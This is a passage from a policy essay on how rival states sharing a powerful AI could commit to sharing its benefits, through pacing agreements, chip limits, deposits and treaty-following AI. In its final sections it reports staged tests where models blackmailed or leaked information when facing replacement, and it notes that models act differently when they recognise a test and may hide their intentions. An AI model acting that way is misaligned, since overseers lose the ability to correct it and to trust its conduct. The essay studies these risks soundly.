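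Three months is a short time for an alliance of ministries. The measuring tools are also least reliable for the most capable models, where they matter most. METR considers its results unreliable for tasks longer than about 16 hours, and the best models reached that level in the spring of 2026.

### Who slowed down in 2026?

The calls to slow AI down in 2026 came mainly from companies that compete with each other. They show what developers will accept and how hard it is to define a pace, though none of them is a bargain between co-owners of one AI. In August, people in the field signed an open letter on pacing the frontier. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth's reading of the letter, in which a pause means stepping on the brakes and pacing means declining to fit the car with a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. Another commenter there had no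 idea how anyone would measure the speed limit.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) urged Anthropic, which Amodei runs, and its rivals to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* sets out his three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would then seek cooperation with authoritarian states, though checking whether those states comply would be difficult.

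Two companies have held work back. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. OpenAI complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Six weeks is about a third of one doubling at the four-month rate. But Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay gives up a good part of any lead Anthropic has.

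On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on capability thresholds and cross each one only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. It would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't say who would verify compliance or what the penalty for a violation would be. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

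Amodei instead wants a law that would let public agencies, or testers they license, block the training or deployment of a model. The law would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. That waiting period is probably the most useful item on either list for a declining partner, because it interrupts the loop in which a lead speeds up the next advance. It's also about as long as the three months that A had to catch a breach.

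Governments have done less. Trump refused to slow down, though according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for his September meeting with Xi. After the meeting, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November. Neither limits what either country may build. The voluntary accord that six American companies signed at the White House doesn't limit what they may build either. The companies have since accepted deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each is to hire an external auditor of model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Although the accord doesn't set a speed limit,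 an auditor with access to training records could one day check whether a company was keeping to one.

### Limits built into chips

Patell and Guest note that a state could preserve an international balance of AI capabilities instead of gaining a decisive advantage and promising restraint. Computing power is the obvious thing to balance because chips are physical objects, few companies make the best ones, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them in a few places.

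A 2024 RAND report, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, examined two ways to build limits into chips. One lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so that its owner can't assemble a larger cluster. The other makes a chip stop after a certain amount of computing unless it receives a new licence. Partners sharing an AI could require both their signatures on each licence, so that neither could train for long without the other's consent.

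A different proposal leaves the chips free to run and lets inspectors detect cheating afterwards. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. Inspectors could then sample some chips and check whether the snapshots fit the training runs the owner declared.

These ideas are at an early stage. Leading AI chips can already prove their identity and run sealed computations, and Nvidia has developed software that estimates where its chips are. But there is no public evidence that any chip on sale enforces a training limit agreed between two rivals. The owner also has years to attack the chip in its own building. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports extracting secret keys from the sealed areas of Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. New features would probably take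 several years to reach most of the world's chips, and China makes some of its own.

Even perfectly enforced limits on chips would restrict only one source of capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a partner that stayed at the agreed limit could do nearly three times as much with the same computing after a year. The partners would have to keep lowering the limit, and the one with the better engineers would still pull ahead. Limits on chips therefore do much more to slow a shift in power caused by spending than one caused by better algorithms.

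### Would a slowdown keep the leader ahead?

The leader and the follower object to a slowdown for opposite reasons. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Many Americans fear that China would carry on and overtake the United States.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Americans exaggerate the risk of losing their lead to China by slowing down. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They learn from American models' answers, adopt methods that others have already proved and benefit from leaks, so they would have less to follow if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk expects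 limits on American computing power to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If companies instead held finished models back for longer before release, the true gap might widen.

If that is right, the Chinese complaint has some force, but how much depends on how the follower's chances would have changed without a freeze. Suppose the follower has a 40% chance of winning a break. A freeze at that level lets the leader credibly promise it anything from 36% to 46% of the benefits. A follower that expected its chance to fall to 30% should welcome the freeze. One that expected its chance to rise to 50% could soon insist on at least 45% of the benefits, so the leader would have to give up almost the whole surplus to persuade it. If the follower expected to reach 55%, it could soon demand at least 49.5%, which is more than the leader could credibly offer. Two governments that each expect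 to pull ahead soon will both refuse a freeze.

The form of the limit affects whether the deal holds. The 1922 treaty fixed a ratio, which kept Japan at 60% of American and British capital ship tonnage while it lasted. A common ceiling, like the thresholds OpenAI proposes, lets the follower catch up while the leader waits. The follower will like a ceiling more, but the leader becomes the declining party and has a reason to break the agreement before its lead is gone.

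### A promise to go slowly

B can break a promise to go slowly, just as it can break a promise to share fairly later. But B would break the promise to go slowly while the two are still close in power, so A could respond if it noticed in time, whereas A can do little about a broken promise to share once B has grown stronger. A pace agreement can therefore turn much of the commitment problem into a problem of detecting violations, though it doesn't remove the commitment problem entirely.

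Efforts to detect violations may also fail. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that in June Anthropic called for a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI development, pointed to agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, and said that laboratories would need a credible way to prove compliance. The 1987 missile treaty had on-site inspectors, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under it. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia for years of testing and deploying a forbidden missile, which Russia denied.

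Evaluators inside the companies would probably see more than inspectors who visit a few times a year. METR's review of Anthropic shows that outsiders can at least estimate how fast a company is progressing when it cooperates, but a partner that meant to cheat would do its secret work somewhere else.

Some slowdowns need little checking, because a state that sufficiently fears losing control of the AI will pause whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues find that when this fear is weaker, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each worries about being the only one to stop. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner of a race would gain less, or when neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible. So partners who share the benefits widely have less reason to exceed the agreed pace.

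The partners' conduct in the meantime also affects whether anyone believes them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic urges care while still racing to superintelligence, and that this leads others to race too.

Partners could copy a clause from the 1922 naval treaty and require notice before anyone abandons the agreed pace. At the current doubling time, two years' notice would span about six doublings, more than enough time for A to recall its engineers and rebuild its own programme. But B could start the faster project in secret and give notice when it was nearly finished, whereas a Japanese shipyard couldn't have hidden a half-built battleship.

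## Can the rising party, or the AI itself, be bound in advance?

A promise to go slowly doesn't help if B is going to pull far ahead anyway. B would have to commit now, while A can still break the agreement, to terms that B will later have the power to ignore. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest study an extreme version of this problem, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that the promise would also serve American interests, because rivals that feel safe have less reason to start a preventive war.

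### Power changes, and so do intentions

A government's good behaviour while others can punish it is weak evidence of how it will behave when they can't. A financial penalty that looks enormous today may also be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They add a type shift problem, which is that a government's intentions can change as new leaders take office or existing leaders want more once they can get it.

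In the running example, suppose B will have a decisive advantage from next period on and could then take the whole AI without loss. If B honours an even split, each party gets 10. If B takes everything, B gets 19.5 and A gets only the 0.5 it collects today. Breaking the agreement now is worth 9 to each party. A therefore keeps the agreement only if it thinks the chance of B taking everything is at most about 10.5%.

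A needn't trust B very much to reach that figure, because A may also doubt that B will ever have such an advantage. Suppose A sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that B gets it. A then stays even if it thinks B would be 40% likely to abuse the advantage, because the overall risk is only 10%. Much of Patell and Guest's optimism rests on such doubts. They think even their best measures would probably fall short if a rival is sure that America will gain the advantage and that America wants to use it.

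Changes of government are harder to deal with because the risk accumulates. A 1% chance each period that hostile leaders take over in B and seize the AI is enough to make A leave, as with the clause that cancels A's rights when AGI arrives.

### What would B's sacrifices prove?

B could try to prove its good intentions with costly signals. Patell and Guest, following the political scientist Kai Quek, sort these signals into four kinds.

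| Device | When B pays | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public promise | Later, and only if B breaks its word | Voters or other countries punish the government |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever B does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever B does | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but B recovers it by keeping its word | Assets that a third party holds in escrow |

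Sunk costs can't reassure A. An honest B gets 10 if A stays and 9 if A leaves, so it would sacrifice up to 1 to persuade A to stay. A B that plans to take everything would sacrifice up to 10.5. A dishonest B will therefore copy any sacrifice an honest B would make, and a sacrifice much larger than 1 should alarm A. Mobilising troops can prove that a state is resolved to fight, because a state that cares little about the dispute won't bear the expense. But in this bargain, the party with the worst intentions has the most to gain from keeping the peace for now. Instalment costs have the same flaw, and B could stop paying them once it had a decisive advantage.

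Public promises are better designed, because the penalty falls only on a government that breaks its word. But it is hard to make the penalty large enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the country gained from it. Other countries normally punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it again, which would matter much less to a state that had grown stronger than all of them. Patell and Guest think such a state would still lose something, since a country that rules by force gives up goodwill it could have had, but they doubt that this would be a large enough penalty.

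Laws could discourage a first strike a little. Congress could insist on being consulted beforehand, for example, so that a president who attacked without asking would face opposition at home. The wording would need care, because a strike by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill that never passed covered only combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. Patell and Guest also suggest stricter congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes, though they warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could lead rivals to think such weapons are close.

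Even a promise with a penalty for breaking it doesn't usually separate honest governments from dishonest ones. In Patell and Guest's appendix models, an aggressive government does better by making the promise, because this avoids an early attack and leaves it free to choose later. The exception is a government so worried about leaving its advantage unused that it would prefer an early conflict. In the example, such a government must expect to lose more than 1 by holding back, and the penalty must be worth at least 10.5 today. It would then refuse to promise, and A could infer from the refusal what to expect.

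### Leaving a deposit

With a deposit, A doesn't need to know what B intends, because even an aggressive B will hold back if it would forfeit at least as much as it would gain by taking over. In the example, A's half of the AI will be worth 10 when B can seize it, so the deposit must be worth 10 at that time, as much as B's own half.

Patell and Guest also calculate how much risk of a change for the worse a rival will accept. The probability must be no higher than what the rival would lose from an early conflict divided by what it would lose from being overrun, which here is 1/9.5, the same 10.5% as before. This condition matters only if the deposit is too small to stop hostile leaders, because it assumes they would act despite the penalty. A large enough deposit deters new leaders too, unless they want dominance more than their predecessors did.

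Escrow is routine in commerce. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow, legal contracts and assurance contracts as ways AI agents could make their commitments binding, through either existing institutions or new ones built for agents. Two companies could use a bank and a court, but Patell and Guest see three difficulties when the parties are states.

- If B gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack the next day. They suggest depositing something that B can go on using, such as AI chips in a country that B doesn't control. B would run them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach.
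- A deposit that governments would accept today may be far too small once AI has made B rich. The deposit could grow with B's economy or, more speculatively, consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects.
- A B with overwhelming power might take the deposit back by force. The holder would have to be ready to destroy it at once, so that B had to overpower A and the holder at the same moment.

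Placing chips abroad would suit a shared AI fairly well, because the partners have to put their data centres somewhere. But B could make up for losing those chips if it had enough at home to run a copy of the weights. The host would also gain leverage over B, and the host may be no more reliable than any other outside guarantor. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such terms today.

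### Taking the option away

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" commitment devices, which make an option less attractive, from "hard" ones, which remove it, as when a general burns the boats his army would need to retreat. Patell and Guest call the hard kind a foreclosure guarantee. With one in place, B can't overrun A even if it wants to, so a change of leaders makes no difference.

An AI could provide such a guarantee by lacking the abilities that would give B a decisive advantage, or by refusing to use them even when B asks. Withholding these abilities is difficult because they tend to come with general competence, so developers would have to suppress them deliberately. Even an AI that never works on weapons could make discoveries in physics or biology that B's own engineers turn into weapons. A guarantee that covered such discoveries would have to stop much useful research.

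A shared AI might need a narrower guarantee, that it will refuse to help either principal shut the other out. For example, it would refuse to write the code that locks A out of the data centre, or to retrain itself on B's instructions alone. B could still do these things with human staff, but more slowly and with a greater risk that somebody warns A.

### Writing the terms into the AI

The simplest version is the sovereignty clause that Patell and Guest would add to the documents that guide models' training. It would repeat a promise the United States has made in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Patell and Guest think the clause would be a useful signal even if officials could get around it fairly easily. The signal would be stronger if the government had to make any changes to the clause public, audited any removal of it and restricted access to models without it.

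*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) goes further and proposes that states write treaties for their AI agents to obey. Such an agent follows its government's instructions unless they would breach the treaty. Before acting, it looks for clauses that might apply, considers their reasonable interpretations and, if necessary, checks the rulings of an arbitration body named in the treaty. It then estimates how likely the action is to breach the treaty, and refuses if the likelihood exceeds a limit the states have agreed on.

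Maas and Olasunkanmi address the declining party's problem. If the leading state's own AI agents carried out its promise to share the benefits of AI, and refused orders to stop, the state would find the promise harder to withdraw. Treaties might also need fewer intrusive inspections, which have caused arms control agreements to fail in the past because they can reveal military secrets.

They also argue that ordinary AI agents will make promises between states less believable. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press or worry about prosecution, and an agent loyal only to its government would do none of this. In experiments they cite, people cheated more when they could delegate a task to a machine, and machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than humans did. So if B replaces its staff with obedient AI agents, A loses some protection against B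 breaking its promises, which A may never have noticed it had.

The two sides' agents might still read the same treaty differently. A government's lawyers usually look for a defensible reading that favours their client, and governments may want their agents to do the same. One side could also plant false evidence of how the parties have applied the treaty. Pravda, a Russian network of websites, has published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence what chatbots learn. In tests, leading chatbots repeated false claims at least a third of the time. Restricting the agents to authenticated records would help. A single shared AI would be the only interpreter, so the partners would argue instead about how to train it.

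An AI agent might conclude that the treaty doesn't apply to it because only states can sign treaties. The states could close this loophole by naming the AI systems in the treaty and accepting responsibility for what those systems do.

### Shields and automatic penalties

Weapons could also be designed to hold B to its promise. An active shield, an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler, is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Active shields would reassure A only if they made up most of B's arsenal and B couldn't set them off with a fake attack. A simpler limit, such as a missile that shuts itself down over A's territory, is easier to trust because the missile only has to detect its own location.

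B could also give A defensive systems before B's power grows, so that A's safety would depend less on B's later goodwill. But A would have to check the systems for hidden faults and hope that B's future AI couldn't find a way past them. Defences that protect A's territory also do little to protect its share of the AI. In the example, if B dictates the terms from next period on, A stays only if its defences secure it about 45% of the AI's value.

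Automatic degradation works like a deposit that no third party holds. When sensors detect a breach, some of B's important assets lock or destroy themselves. For example, a switch might cut power to military data centres. If the shared AI were the asset, a breach would have to destroy half of its value to leave B with nothing to gain.

False alarms are the main danger, and A might cause one on purpose. If each false alarm also permanently destroys half of the AI's value, and false alarms occur in more than about 1.3% of periods, each partner would do better to break the agreement at the start, even if neither would ever cheat.

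The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similarly structured penalty. If a participant reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, UN sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. Even an automatic penalty may therefore need governments willing to apply it.

### What would have to be true?

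An AI can bind B only if it reliably keeps the terms, A can verify that it does, B has no secret system that lacks the terms, and every successor to the AI inherits them. If any one of these conditions fails, B could escape the terms.

Current models don't keep terms reliably enough. In February 2026, Patell and Guest called this an unsolved technical problem, because users still find ways to get models to do things their developers have forbidden. *Treaty-Following AI* reports tests in which several leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement, often against direct orders. The tests were staged, so they don't show how often a deployed model would misbehave, but a treaty would matter most in such unusual situations.

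Legal skill is probably the smaller problem. AI-written entries in the 2025 Jessup moot court, an international law competition for students, received average to superior marks and a few near-perfect ones, though the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and writing. Maas and Olasunkanmi conclude that today's agents are too brittle to follow treaties in practice, but they expect more capable ones fairly soon. Law-following AI more broadly is also still at the research stage. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

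Verification looks harder still. A could question the model, but some models behave differently when they recognise a test, as the 20 models did in the study of judgments about war. A could also read the model's written reasoning, but that often doesn't match how the model reached its answer. Models that learn not to show bad intentions may only be hiding them. Even if A were satisfied with the model it examined, A would have to confirm that B hadn't retrained the model since.

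Joint ownership makes this part easier. If A helps to train the shared AI and holds one of the keys to it, A can see what goes into the model, and B can't alter it alone. Two rivals with separate AIs would have to rely on inspections, and Patell and Guest describe the technology for those as fairly new.

Joint ownership of one AI doesn't help A detect another that B has built in secret. B could let the shared AI go on obeying the agreement and use the secret one for everything else. To rule this out, B would have to prove that it had no hidden data centre capable of training a rival model. A would therefore need to track large amounts of computing power across B's whole territory, which few governments would allow.

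Successors raise the same problem, because AI already helps to develop new AI, and a model that keeps the terms might help B build one that doesn't. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the terms. They expect this to be even harder than controlling a single model, since the refusal would have to last through many generations of retraining. A would also have to watch B's human engineers, who could build a successor without the AI's help.

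### What if the terms are wrong?

Binding an AI successfully would create dangers. Safety researchers want to be able to change an AI's goals because training may have gone wrong in ways nobody noticed at first, and owners can't correct an AI that resists all changes to its terms. Patell and Guest add that a method that can lock in respect for sovereignty could also lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

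The partners could allow changes only when both agree. This keeps correction possible and stops B from rewriting the terms alone. But either partner could refuse an urgent repair until the other made concessions, and once B had a decisive advantage, it might force A to agree.

Binding commitments can back threats as well as promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitments made through AI could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and could be impossible to undo in a high-stakes situation. In the running example, suppose A could programme its agents to leave unless it received 54% of the AI. B would accept 46%, which is worth 9.2, because a break would give it only 9. If both partners did this at the same time, the deal would collapse although neither wanted it to. Patell and Guest raise the related worry that once the United States can bind itself, rivals may press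 it to accept unreasonable terms.

Long-lasting deals are also harder to negotiate. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) points out that states must agree on a deal's terms before they can enforce them. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheat has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon agrees that a long future makes deals easier to enforce, but he shows that it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms. He thinks this may explain the early Cold War arms race better than the older theory does. Unlike the effect Tingley tested, the incentive to hold out doesn't depend on a shift in power.

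Suppose A and B disagree over who gets 55% and who gets 45%, and neither earns anything until they agree. If the terms expire five periods from now, a party loses more by holding out for even one period than it gains from the better share. If they expire in 14 periods, a party gains by holding out for one period if the other side then gives in. If they are permanent, it gains by holding out for three. Partners who can bind the AI for longer may therefore take longer to agree on its objectives.

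Delay hurts the declining party more, because its alternative to a deal gets worse while the talks go on. That party may therefore accept hurried terms, which are more likely to contain mistakes that a permanent commitment would preserve.

Temporary terms would reduce both problems. Patell and Guest note that rivals may need reassurance only until they catch up or the balance of power changes in some other way. The usefulness of such terms depends heavily on how long that takes. If B took everything once the terms expired, they would have to protect A's half for about 45 periods for A to stay. If A had an 80% chance of catching up before they expired, and could then keep its half, 14 periods would be enough.
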